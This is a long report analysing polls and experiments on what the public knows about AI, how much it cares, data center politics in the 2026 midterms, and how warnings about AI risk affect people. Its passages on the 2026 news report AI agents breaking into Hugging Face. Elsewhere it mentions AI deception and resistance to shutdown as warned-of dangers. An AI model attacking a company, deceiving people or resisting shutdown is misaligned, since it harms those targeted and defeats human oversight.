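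Bryson Gillette put the 24% of people who got at least 12 answers right in a high-knowledge group, the 61% who got eight to 11 right in a moderate group, and the remaining 15% in a low group. If each question had only two possible answers, that AI can do the thing or that it can't, someone guessing at random would get eight right on average. They would have a 56% chance of being in the moderate group, a 40% chance of being in the low group, and a 4% chance of being in the high group. The comparison is rough because the real questionnaire offered more than two answers. It suggests that a moderate score is weak evidence of knowledge, but that Americans know more about AI than a random guesser would, chiefly because so many of them reached the high group.

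The test has other limitations. The institute that paid for it campaigns for a pause in AI development, and deception and resistance to shutdown are among the dangers it warns about. Experts could also dispute some of the answers, such as that AI cannot feel genuine emotions. Any list of what AI can do goes out of date quickly, so someone who learned the right answers in 2024 might get some of them wrong today.

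People do better on facts they can pick up by using a chatbot. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 about "hallucination", the specialists' word for a chatbot making things up. About 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounded definite, and about 68% rejected the claim that an AI connected to the internet would never make things up. Yet only 47% had heard people say that AI can hallucinate, and 40% said they knew what the word meant. Just over half had seen a chatbot give a wrong answer that sounded real, so many of them may have learned about the problem that way without learning the word for it.

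Pollsters and campaigners who use jargon in their questions will make people look more ignorant than they are. Surveys rarely test whether people recognize terms such as AGI, superintelligence or alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend). Bryson Gillette avoided this problem by describing "Expert-level AI" and "Superhuman AI" in plain words before asking about them, but people who have just read a description are no longer typical of the public.

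Eom and colleagues also asked Americans whether they agreed that generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do, a belief that matters more to the debate over advanced AI. About 42% agreed, a third disagreed, and the rest took neither side. The statement can be read loosely, since chatbots do usually follow instructions, but a person who believed it literally would have trouble seeing how anyone could lose control of an AI system.

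### Knowledge of laws and policy

Very few surveys ask about named AI laws, but a German one did. In June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, the polling company Forsa telephoned 1,506 people aged 14 and over for the German government. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed the answers and estimated that only 23% had heard of the planned regulation. Even among people who were very strongly interested in AI, 60% had not.

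About 90% of the Germans surveyed wanted legal requirements for AI. When asked whether the EU's regulation was appropriate, too strict or not strict enough, only 8% said they didn't know. Most of the others had never heard of the regulation before the interviewer called, so they must have formed their opinion during the call.

In February and March 2026, a third of Annenberg's respondents were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI, but only 1% were unsure whether the government had done too little to regulate it. The second question is easier because people can answer it from a general feeling about AI. The difference may also depend on how clearly each question offered "not sure" as an answer.

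Dana could sincerely tell a pollster that the government should do more about AI without knowing which government she meant. This matters when activists cite polls as a mandate for a particular bill. The German figures are from 2023, and awareness of the AI Act has probably risen since it became law, but nothing suggests that most people know what is in it.

### Why self-reports mislead

Overclaiming is easiest to see when researchers ask people to rate their own knowledge and then test them. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 45% of high scorers said they had a basic understanding of AI and 35% said they had a working knowledge, compared with 42% and 31% of moderate scorers. Self-ratings were therefore a poor guide to which of these two groups a person was in. Low scorers rated themselves lower, but 59% still claimed a basic understanding or a working knowledge.

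People who rated their knowledge of AI highest may have been among the least informed about some things. A quarter of those who called their knowledge advanced or expert thought that someone or something would prevent the development of AI as capable as human experts, compared with 26% of low scorers and 8% of high scorers. Self-described experts were also about as likely as low scorers, or slightly more likely, to support development without restrictions. These are opinions about the future, so they don't prove ignorance, and some self-described experts work in the industry and may have other reasons for their views. Still, their similarity to low scorers is a reason to be careful with any survey that divides the public by self-rated knowledge.

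Answers to "how much have you heard?" are also unstable. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.56, where 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same order from least to most heard, and 0 would mean that the first answers didn't help predict the second. The share who had heard "a great deal" fell from 27% to 23%, even though the total amount a person has heard about AI should only grow. People probably answer by comparing AI with whatever else has been in the news lately, or by thinking of what they have heard in the past few weeks.

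A general question about how much people have heard about AI can miss a change in attention to one part of the subject. Between the same two surveys, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, although people reported hearing no more about AI overall.

### Who follows AI most closely

Young people say they follow AI the most. In Annenberg's survey of June and July, 57% of adults under 30 said they had heard a great deal or a lot about it, compared with 28% of people aged 65 and over. CBS News (2026) reports that younger people are also more likely to say they use AI and understand it well.

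On the knowledge test, however, older people did better. Nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or older, and more than a third of the low scorers were between 18 and 34, both larger than those groups' shares of the population. Older people may know more of what is in the news, where stories about AI deceiving its users tend to appear. Careless answers could also explain part of the result, since people who rush through an online survey score badly whatever they know, and pollsters have found that such people often say they are young. One test can't settle which age group knows more, but it is a good reason not to rely on young people's own claims to be the best informed.

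People with a college education made up 53% of the high scorers and 22% of the low scorers, which fits the knowledge-gap hypothesis. Men and women scored about equally well, although young men were especially likely to claim working or advanced knowledge of AI.

In both of Annenberg's surveys, the share of people who said they had heard a great deal or a lot about AI was 12 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. In Germany, 29% of people who planned to vote for a party of the left had heard of the EU's regulation, compared with 19% on the right and 13% of everyone else, including people who didn't plan to vote. The surveys don't explain these differences. Democrats and Republicans also differ in age and education, and Annenberg's figures don't separate the effects of those from the effect of party.

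Interest in AI predicted awareness of the regulation better than party did. Cremaschi and colleagues estimated that 7% of Germans with no interest in AI had heard of the regulation, compared with 40% of those with a very strong interest. The gap was much smaller between people who had talked about AI with friends, 26% of whom were aware of the regulation, and those who hadn't, at 18%. The researchers treated interest as a cause of awareness, but hearing about a new law could also make someone interested. The result is close to what Converse would have expected in either case.

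### Using AI and understanding it

People who use AI heavily are more likely than non-users to say they have heard a lot about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 65% of heavy users (those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month) said they had heard a great deal or a lot, compared with 26% of people who had not used it at all. Among non-users, 19% said they had heard nothing.

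When Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge of AI, however, high scorers used AI about as often as everyone else. Low scorers differed a little, in that 29% had never used an AI tool. Using AI at least once may go with knowing something about it, but there is no sign that daily use adds much, and people can use a chatbot without learning how it works. Daily users also resembled low scorers in being unusually open to unrestricted development.

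People also often use AI without knowing it. Gillespie and colleagues found in 2022 that 68% of people across 17 countries had used common tools that rely on AI, but 41% were unaware that these tools used it. Half did not know that email filters used AI. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans to pick out technologies that used AI, and only 28% correctly included the recommendations on Netflix or Amazon.

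Even the number of AI users is uncertain. In February 2026, 51% of Pew's respondents said they did not use chatbots, while only 16% of Annenberg's respondents that winter said they had not used or interacted with AI in the past month. These figures can both be correct, since a person who reads an automatic summary above her search results has interacted with AI but may never have opened a chatbot. By June and July, the share of non-users in Annenberg's survey had risen to 21%. Some people may have stopped using AI, and others may have changed their minds about what counts as using it.

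### The news about slowing down

General questions about AI can't show how many people follow advanced AI issues. The best recent evidence on that comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on September 20, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight. That news was about the pace of AI development, not a product or a local building site.

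The poll took place in September, the month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Pew's latest figures are from February and Annenberg's interviews ended on July 19, so neither reflects the September news. Awareness of the debate about advanced AI could have grown a great deal since those surveys.

People who say they "followed" a story may know very little about it, though. The article doesn't quote the poll question, but a question about a particular story has to describe it, and someone who saw just one headline can recognize the description and say yes. They may also say yes because they feel a duty to follow the news. Pollsters could learn more by first asking people which AI stories they remember from the past month, then asking those who name the slowdown what the companies wanted and why. Fewer than 69% would name the story and answer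 correctly, though how far below is unknown.

In the same poll, 55% said slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. The remaining third were unsure or did not answer, which suggests that many people may not have had firm views. By contrast, when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans that month how concerned they were that AI might threaten human survival, 98% gave an answer.

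### Whether most people follow advanced AI issues

The claim that most people in the United States do not follow advanced AI issues is probably out of date, if following an issue means having heard of it. The Reuters/Ipsos figure would have to be almost 20 points too high for those who had followed the slowdown story to be a minority. With a margin of three points, sampling error alone is very unlikely to produce an error that large. Overclaiming could, but it would have to come mostly from people who had never seen the story and wanted to look well informed, since anyone who had glimpsed a headline would count as aware by this standard.

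The claim still looks right if "following" means understanding. Only about a quarter of Americans did well on the 2025 test, which covered what AI could do but not the harder question of why a capable system might escape control. People may have learned some of the answers from the events of 2026, since news of AI agents breaking into a company is memorable and shows what they can do, but no survey has repeated the test. Even if the share of high scorers had doubled within a year, it would still be slightly less than half.

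In everyday use, following an issue means keeping up with it over time, a standard that falls between these two. No survey has yet asked the same people about advanced AI month after month, so the number who follow it in this sense is unknown. In a 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, half of Americans said they had thought about AI's long-term effects with some frequency, but this is another self-report, and long-term effects include jobs and schools as well as loss of control.

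An activist group's advertisement saying that AI companies want to slow down would be news to at most three in ten Americans, if people answered the Reuters/Ipsos poll truthfully. An advertisement explaining how an AI system could resist being shut down would tell most of its audience something new.

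## How much AI worries people, and how much it weighs with them

Americans favored caution about AI before many of them worried about it. In April 2023, a few weeks after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, the research organization Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 American adults. It estimated that half of the public supported a pause on AI research and a quarter opposed one. Yet about seven in ten people worried day to day only a little or not at all about AI. Asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

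These answers are compatible. Most people want engineers to inspect dams, even though few worry much about them. But a politician who ignored AI in 2023 had little reason to fear losing votes over it.

In 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of AI's risks, surveyed 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, Ireland, France and Germany. Respondents ranked AI low among their concerns, but many expected it to worsen the issues they ranked higher. This suggested that AI might become a political issue through its effects on something voters already cared about, such as jobs or household bills, which is roughly what happened in the United States a year later.

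### Concern in autumn 2026

By late September 2026, a large majority of Americans said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

The total of 73%, which made the headlines, combines people with quite different views. Someone can be somewhat concerned about a disaster she thinks very unlikely, because it would be so bad. The words "could potentially" also make it easy to express concern, since few people would insist that harm was impossible.

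ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,545 adults in October and asked about the level of risk instead. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that a third of Americans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. That is close to Quinnipiac's figure for people who were very concerned. Many more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions without it (62%) or increasing economic inequality (54%).

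A third of the public is still a lot of people to rate human extinction a high risk. But that figure isn't comparable with the 4% from 2023, so it doesn't show that fear grew eightfold. In 2023, people had to choose between AI and other causes of extinction, so someone who thought AI was very dangerous but nuclear war more dangerous would have counted only towards nuclear war.

When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Many people seem to fear both, but find harm by humans easier to believe in when they have to choose. Campaigners who warn about loss of control are therefore describing a danger that most people take seriously but only a third rank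 above human misuse.

Three polls in autumn 2026 asked about the pace of AI development, and the results depended heavily on which answers people could choose from. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down would be a good thing. In a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, 64% said the current pace was too fast. Most of the others thought it was about right, according to the Los Angeles Times. Quinnipiac offered four statements about what American AI companies should do. About 30% of people chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down, which adds up to 77%.

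An activist could cite a real poll showing 77% support for slowing AI development, and an industry lobbyist could cite one showing 55%. The lower figure is partly due to the many Reuters/Ipsos respondents who took neither side. Majorities favored going slower in every version of the question, so the direction of opinion is fairly certain, but the size of the majority is not. Far fewer people supported stopping than slowing down.

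People also supported rules by very large margins. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. But many respondents wanted a slower pace anyway, so a question that mentioned higher prices, or China overtaking the United States, would have tested their support harder. In AP-NORC's poll, slightly fewer than half of adults said it was highly important for the government to focus on competing with China.

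Many of the people who dislike AI don't feel that it has harmed them. In the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 49% said it was bad for them personally and 50% said it was good for them. Adults under 30 were the most negative, with 65% calling it bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that she had "all the normal concerns". She expected AI to make people lazy and cost them personal connections, but its speed did not really bother her. Campaigners would probably fail to persuade someone like her, even though a poll could accurately count her as concerned.

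### What people raise themselves

Few people mention AI when pollsters ask them to name issues in their own words. For AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), 1,146 adults named up to five priorities for the government in the coming year. About seven in ten mentioned an economic issue, 44% immigration and 41% health care. AP-NORC's summary includes some subjects that few people raised, such as women's rights and abortion at 4%, but not AI.

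In July 2026, Pew asked registered voters which one issue they would most like to hear candidates for Congress talk about. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) lists every answer given by at least 4% of them, and AI is not on the list. Economic issues came first at 29%, and about half of those answers were about the cost of living. Government ethics and reform followed at 9%, immigration at 7%, health care at 5%, and foreign policy and President Trump at 4% each. AI also ranked low when the issues came from a prepared list, placing 29th out of 39 in a ranking Gizmodo reported that April.

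But a low score on an open question does not prove that people are indifferent. Only 5% of Pew's respondents named health care, yet KSAT's *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of registered voters counted it among their top issues in October. When people can name only one subject, almost every subject gets a small share. AP-NORC's respondents could name five, so the limit on answers is a weaker explanation for AI's absence from that summary.

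Researchers also have to sort thousands of open-ended answers into categories. If Dana told Pew that she wanted to hear about the data center pushing up her electricity bill, a researcher might reasonably file her answer under the cost of living. The economic total may therefore include some concern connected with AI, although nobody outside Pew can say how much.

Both surveys recorded what people raised before the year's most dramatic AI news, the break-in at Hugging Face. Pew finished interviewing on July 12, a few days before the public learned about the break-in, and AP-NORC asked its open question seven months earlier.

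### How the wording of a question changes the weight of AI

In polls from the last weeks of the 2026 midterm campaign, the share of people for whom AI or data centers mattered ranged from 3% to more than half. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes an NBC News poll of voters, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives figures from Gallup and AP-NORC. Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* covers another AP-NORC question. CBS News reported the exit polls used in the last row of the table.

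| Poll | What people said about the issue | AI or data centers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | AI data centers: 3% | Cost of living: the most common answer |
| Gallup, October | Extremely important to their vote | Data center construction: 30% | Iran: 47% |
| AP-NORC, October | Among the most important issues in their vote | AI: 35% | Economy: 85% |
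| AP-NORC, October | Should be one of the next Congress's highest priorities | New laws regulating AI: about 40% | Lowering the cost of living: about 80% |
| Exit polls, November | A major factor in their vote | AI data centers: more than half | Cost of living: about 90% |

One voter's answers could be consistent with this whole range of results. Suppose an interviewer outside a polling place asks Dana about a series of issues, and she calls the cost of living, corruption and AI data centers major factors. Asked to choose just one, she picks the economy. Without changing her mind, she belongs to both the majority in the exit poll and the 97% who did not choose data centers in the NBC poll.

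The polls differ mainly in how many issues a person can choose. AP-NORC let respondents call any number of issues most important. The shares who chose the economy, the cost of living, health care, the war in Iran and AI add up to 337%, so the average person chose more than three of those five. The NBC poll let each voter choose only one issue, and few chose data centers.

The polls also set different thresholds, since calling an issue a major factor takes less conviction than calling it extremely important. According to CBS News, about the same number of voters called corruption a major factor as called the cost of living one. When voters call several issues major factors, they can't mean that each one decided their vote.

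AI's rank among issues is more informative than its percentage. In each of these polls, it came well behind the leading issue but not at the bottom. About as many voters wanted Congress to make new AI laws a high priority as wanted it to prioritize investigating the Trump administration, and slightly fewer, about three in ten, wanted it to prioritize ending military aid to Israel. Politicians and journalists argue about both of those subjects constantly.

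The exit poll also can't separate objections to data centers themselves from worries about AI. Voters could call "AI data centers" a major factor because they disliked the noise from a nearby site or because they wanted to slow down the race to build superintelligence. Someone who voted for a candidate promising construction jobs at a new data center could give the same answer, because pollsters didn't ask which side voters were on. Supporters were probably a small part of the total, since most voters opposed having a data center in their community.

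Voters may also not know their own reasons very well. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centers can sincerely call them a major factor in a vote she would have cast anyway. CBS News reports that most Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so the issue evidently did not matter enough to most of them to change their vote.

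Even the smallest of these numbers could matter to a campaign, because 3% of an electorate of 100 million is three million people. They would be a sizable issue public in Converse's sense if they would give the same answer next year and care about AI as well as the buildings.

### Data centers as the route into politics

Data centers quickly brought AI into American elections, with the first signs appearing in the Virginia and New Jersey state elections in autumn 2025. Fortune (2025) noted at the time that no exit poll could yet show whether data centers had influenced people's votes. It cited a September poll in which 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby. In December, another Fortune article (2025) argued that voters were linking data centers' demand for electricity to their household bills, and that this had helped Democrats win in both states.

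Opposition to data centers grew during 2026. By July, support had fallen sharply among all Americans, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. In late September, 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed an AI data center in their community. PBS News described candidates in August as racing to take positions on data centers. Levy (2026), in *All the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections*, wrote that the disputes had disrupted the plans of some of the world's richest companies.

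On election day, voters decided 41 ballot measures about data centers, most of which proposed bans, temporary halts or tighter zoning rules. Opponents of data centers won 39 by Reason's count and 40 by Talking Points Memo's. These results are stronger evidence than survey answers because the votes had consequences. They do not show how the whole country would vote, since campaigners are more likely to get a measure onto the ballot where many people already object to a project.

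A data center is also less likely than advanced AI to seem distant to people, or beyond their power to stop. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac University, said, "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." Eriech Tapia, a 30-year-old from Arlington, Virginia, started wondering about data centers after driving past a long row of new ones. He told the Associated Press that they could help the country compete but that he worried about how much electricity they used.

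It is less clear that electricity bills are the main reason people object to data centers. Reason calls higher electricity prices voters' primary concern about data centers, and concludes that some of the anger about the cost of living is really anger about data centers. But in the August survey described by Talking Points Memo, people mentioned utility bills much less often than the environment. The Salata Institute (2026), a climate research center at Harvard, found in the spring that people's support for a nearby data center depended most on whether they expected it to make their community a better or worse place to live. These findings can be reconciled if bills matter more to voters choosing between candidates than to residents objecting to a particular site. Still, it is risky to assume that voters who named the cost of living were really concerned about data centers.

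Observers also disagree about how much the issue helped candidates. Before the election, campaign staff from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centers were performing poorly with voters. Afterwards, an analysis of advertising found that Democrats who emphasized data centers tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The magazine Reason suggests that nearly every candidate had turned against data centers by the election, so Democrats gained little by attacking them. Reason supports data centers, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate voters' dislike of them. Its explanation is plausible, and would mean an issue can matter a great deal to voters without deciding a race. Candidates in difficult districts may also have been more likely to try the message, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of whether it worked.

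These victories are hard for campaigners on advanced AI to use, because most people who oppose data centers have local reasons. A senator who won by opposing data centers knows that her voters don't want one beside their homes, but she has learned very little about whether they want laws on AI agents that act without permission. She could also keep her promise by having the company build in another state.

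### Whether the events of 2026 changed beliefs or their weight

The year had more alarming AI news than any before it. After the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, called in a September essay for the industry to slow down. Trump dismissed such warnings as a "hoax". If these events changed people's beliefs, more people should have become worried about AI. But according to agenda-setting theory, the news could also have made AI matter more to people whose opinion of it stayed the same.

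The available polls show little change in general beliefs about AI. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 53% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought it would do more good than harm, about the same as in March. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that about the same share of Americans feared for humankind's future as in August 2025.

Quinnipiac's question is a poor test of how the July break-in affected people's views of AI, because it asks about their day-to-day lives. Someone could learn that AI agents had attacked a company, become much more afraid of losing control of AI, and still expect a chatbot to help with her work. The Reuters/Ipsos question is closer to what the news was about, so the stable answers to it are stronger evidence that the break-in didn't change views much. Neither result rules out a small change. If Quinnipiac interviewed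 about 1,200 people each time, chance alone could move the result by around four points and hide a real shift of that size.

A steady average can also hide people moving in opposite directions. If a tenth of people became alarmed in September and another tenth decided the warnings were a hoax, the average would stay the same. Researchers could detect this only by interviewing the same people twice.

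Some narrower opinions did change. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. A general rise in pessimism doesn't explain this increase. AP-NORC (2026) found that 73% of Americans thought the country was heading in the wrong direction in September 2026, compared with 75% in September 2025.

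The rise in opposition to data centers is just as clear, but it began too early for the autumn's warnings to have caused it. Annenberg's surveys had already found it by July 19, before almost all the news about those warnings. People's beliefs changed most about electricity, water and neighborhoods, which local disputes had kept in the news for months, and least about human survival, the subject of the most dramatic stories.

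It is harder to tell whether AI came to matter more to people. Reason argues that 3% in the NBC poll is a large increase, because in 2024 nobody would have called data centers the country's most important issue. That is probably true, but it is a guess about a poll that didn't include the question. Pew's result of less than 4% in July and NBC's 3% in October don't suggest a surge, although one question was about campaign topics and the other about national problems. The 35% who told AP-NORC that AI was among the most important issues in their vote can't show a trend without an earlier figure for comparison.

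Pollsters' choice of questions gives a rough indication that AI has become more prominent. In 2025 no exit poll covered data centers, but a year later the national questionnaire included a question about them. Editors and pollsters add an issue when they think it has become important, so the new question shows at least that their judgment changed. Older polls without an AI question therefore cannot show that nobody cared about AI.

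Commitment rose most clearly among the few people who were ready to act, such as the hundreds who volunteered for PauseAI in the week of Coxon's warning. This is what one would expect if alarming news mostly moved people who were already worried.

Voters also had a war and rising prices to think about. About seven in ten wanted the next Congress to make ending the war in Iran a top priority, and eight in ten said the same of lowering the cost of living. As with climate change during the pandemic, people may have given AI less attention without becoming less worried about it. If the war ended and prices settled, AI could rise in the rankings even if voters' fear of it didn't increase.

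## What happens when people are told about AI risk

The alarming news of 2026 hardly changed general beliefs about AI in national polls. Yet in experiments, people who read or hear a warning about AI usually become more worried, sometimes within minutes. One likely reason for the difference is that experiments make participants pay attention to a warning that people could otherwise scroll past. Researchers know much less about how long the worry lasts or whether people act on it.

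### Early tests of news stories

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that has placed articles about AI risk in the media since 2021, was among the first to test whether such articles work. In December 2022 it began asking people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counted people as aware of the danger if they wrote "AI", "robots" or "computers", but not if they wrote "technology". About 7% named AI in the first round, and 12% did in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

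In that second round, the Existential Risk Observatory showed each of 350 Americans one of seven news items, with 50 people per item, and then repeated its questions. Of those shown an item from The Economist, 52% either named AI for the first time or moved it up their list, compared with about 30% of those shown either of two Fox News items. People's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item. Their concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

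The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people better, since more than 80% of participants trusted The Economist and fewer than two thirds trusted Fox News. But the items also differed in content. One of the Fox items was a video about the White House's response to concerns about AI, while an essay in TIME argued for shutting down AI development. With only 50 people per item, each percentage also has a margin of error of about 14 points. To its credit, the Observatory reported that an article co-written by its founder, Otto Barten, was among the least effective at raising people's estimates.

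A bigger problem is that the tests had no control group. People who have just watched a clip about AI wiping out humanity, and are then asked the same question about extinction as before, can easily guess which answer the researchers want. They may also name AI just because it is on their minds.

### A public lecture at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for 35 minutes. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that chatbots might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

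*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the anonymous answers that 89 people gave just before and just after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (61%) did not change their answer.

People who had previously heard less about the argument changed their minds more:

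| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers had started with estimates similar to everyone else's, so they were not just catching up. But Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known beforehand. An attendee whose view had just changed might have concluded that she couldn't have known much before. Since 20% of the experts is two people, the fall in that group could also easily be due to chance.

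Newcomers also became much more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret the general rise in confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. The rise could also mean that an hour with one persuasive speaker makes people overconfident about a subject that is new to them.

When other researchers put a similar question to AI specialists in 2023, the median answer was 5%. We can learn little about the general public from this event, because the audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title. Only about half of the roughly 180 people in the hall completed both surveys, and those who were unimpressed may have been less likely to complete the second. There was again no control group, and the speaker was one of the study's two authors. For a campaigner, the makeup of the audience may matter as much as the average change.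 Only 16 of the 89 respondents had heard little or nothing about the argument, so the lecture mostly reached people who were already familiar with it and had less need to hear it.

### One sitting with a frightening text

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives a better indication of how a warning affects people who didn't seek it out. The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person read one of five packets. Four explained an AI technology in neutral terms. The fifth, called "Doomsday", contained excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks, including a claim that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Participants earned $16.50 and took 38 minutes on average. They also had to pass a reading test, and 97 of the 100 people given the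 Doomsday packet did.

After reading it, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith that testing could make AI safe. The researchers used Bayes factors to measure how strong the evidence for these changes was. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as likely if people's views changed as if they did not. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. A large Bayes factor doesn't necessarily mean that people changed their minds by much.

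The evidence favored little or no change in how much people blamed users or developers for harm, or in whether they expected AI to replace human workers. The result was inconclusive on whether people thought humans might lose control of AI, which is the danger campaigners on advanced AI most want people to understand. The researchers used different questions about control before and after the reading, which would have made a modest change harder to detect. Still, it seems clearer that the reading worsened people's general impression of AI than that it changed any particular belief about it.

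The experiment was mainly designed to test the effect of *anthropomorphic* language, which describes machines as if they were people. Critics worry that phrases such as "how they think" give the public false ideas about AI. Hou and colleagues wrote two versions of their neutral packets, one saying that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Among the 718 people who read these packets, the wording made little or no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes, and the result for the other was inconclusive. Whether a campaign uses anthropomorphic language probably matters less than the content of its message, at least on first reading.

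### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics of AI safety campaigns think that warnings about extinction do damage even when they persuade people. They argue that the warnings divert attention from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and so benefit the companies responsible for those harms.

Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risk, AI's present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The Observatory and the Harvard researchers had not used a control group.

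In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by an average of 0.28 points on a five-point scale, as if 28 in every 100 people had moved up one point and the rest had not changed their rating. The rise was 0.25 points in the third experiment, but on a ten-point version of the question it was small enough to be due to chance.

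Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. It rose slightly in the first experiment. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, as the critics would predict. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and three or four would look significant by chance even if all the effects were zero. After they corrected for this, the drop was borderline significant, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

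This is good evidence that reading a headline about extinction won't make Dana stop caring about deepfakes. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if no voter had changed her mind, a minister with time for only one AI bill could replace a clause on biased hiring software with one on loss of control.

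### Extinction or everyday harms

Even if people can worry about both kinds of danger, campaigners must choose which to lead with. Trippenbach and colleagues argue for leading with harm to jobs, children and relationships, because warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize the public. The evidence for the psychological barriers they cite, such as the fear of death, is uneven, and they acknowledge having no direct evidence that these barriers apply to AI, though they also ran a test of their own.

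In October 2025, researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question they saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored best on average. Messages about children came a close second, according to the researchers, and worked most consistently. Messages about existential risk scored worst overall, and worst or second-worst in most population groups.

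The researchers conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but their test doesn't support a claim that strong. It ranks messages against one another, so a message can finish last and still persuade many people. It also records what people expect would motivate them, and nobody had to sign a petition or contact anyone. Their other evidence is even less directly related to action. A five-country survey measured stated worry, with 57% of people concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, and their internet search data measured curiosity.

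Some of their results also complicate the advice. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore lead people to take a course without making them politically active. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while people often rejected messages about inequality, which is an everyday harm. Perhaps it matters more whether people can picture the danger than whether it is small or already here. Each theme also had just three messages, so one bad sentence could lower the results for the whole theme, as happened with mental health.

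The four researchers are not neutral. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Seismic had also published a similar report before the message test. But the researchers say they were moved by warnings of mortal danger, so they were not looking for an excuse to dismiss them.

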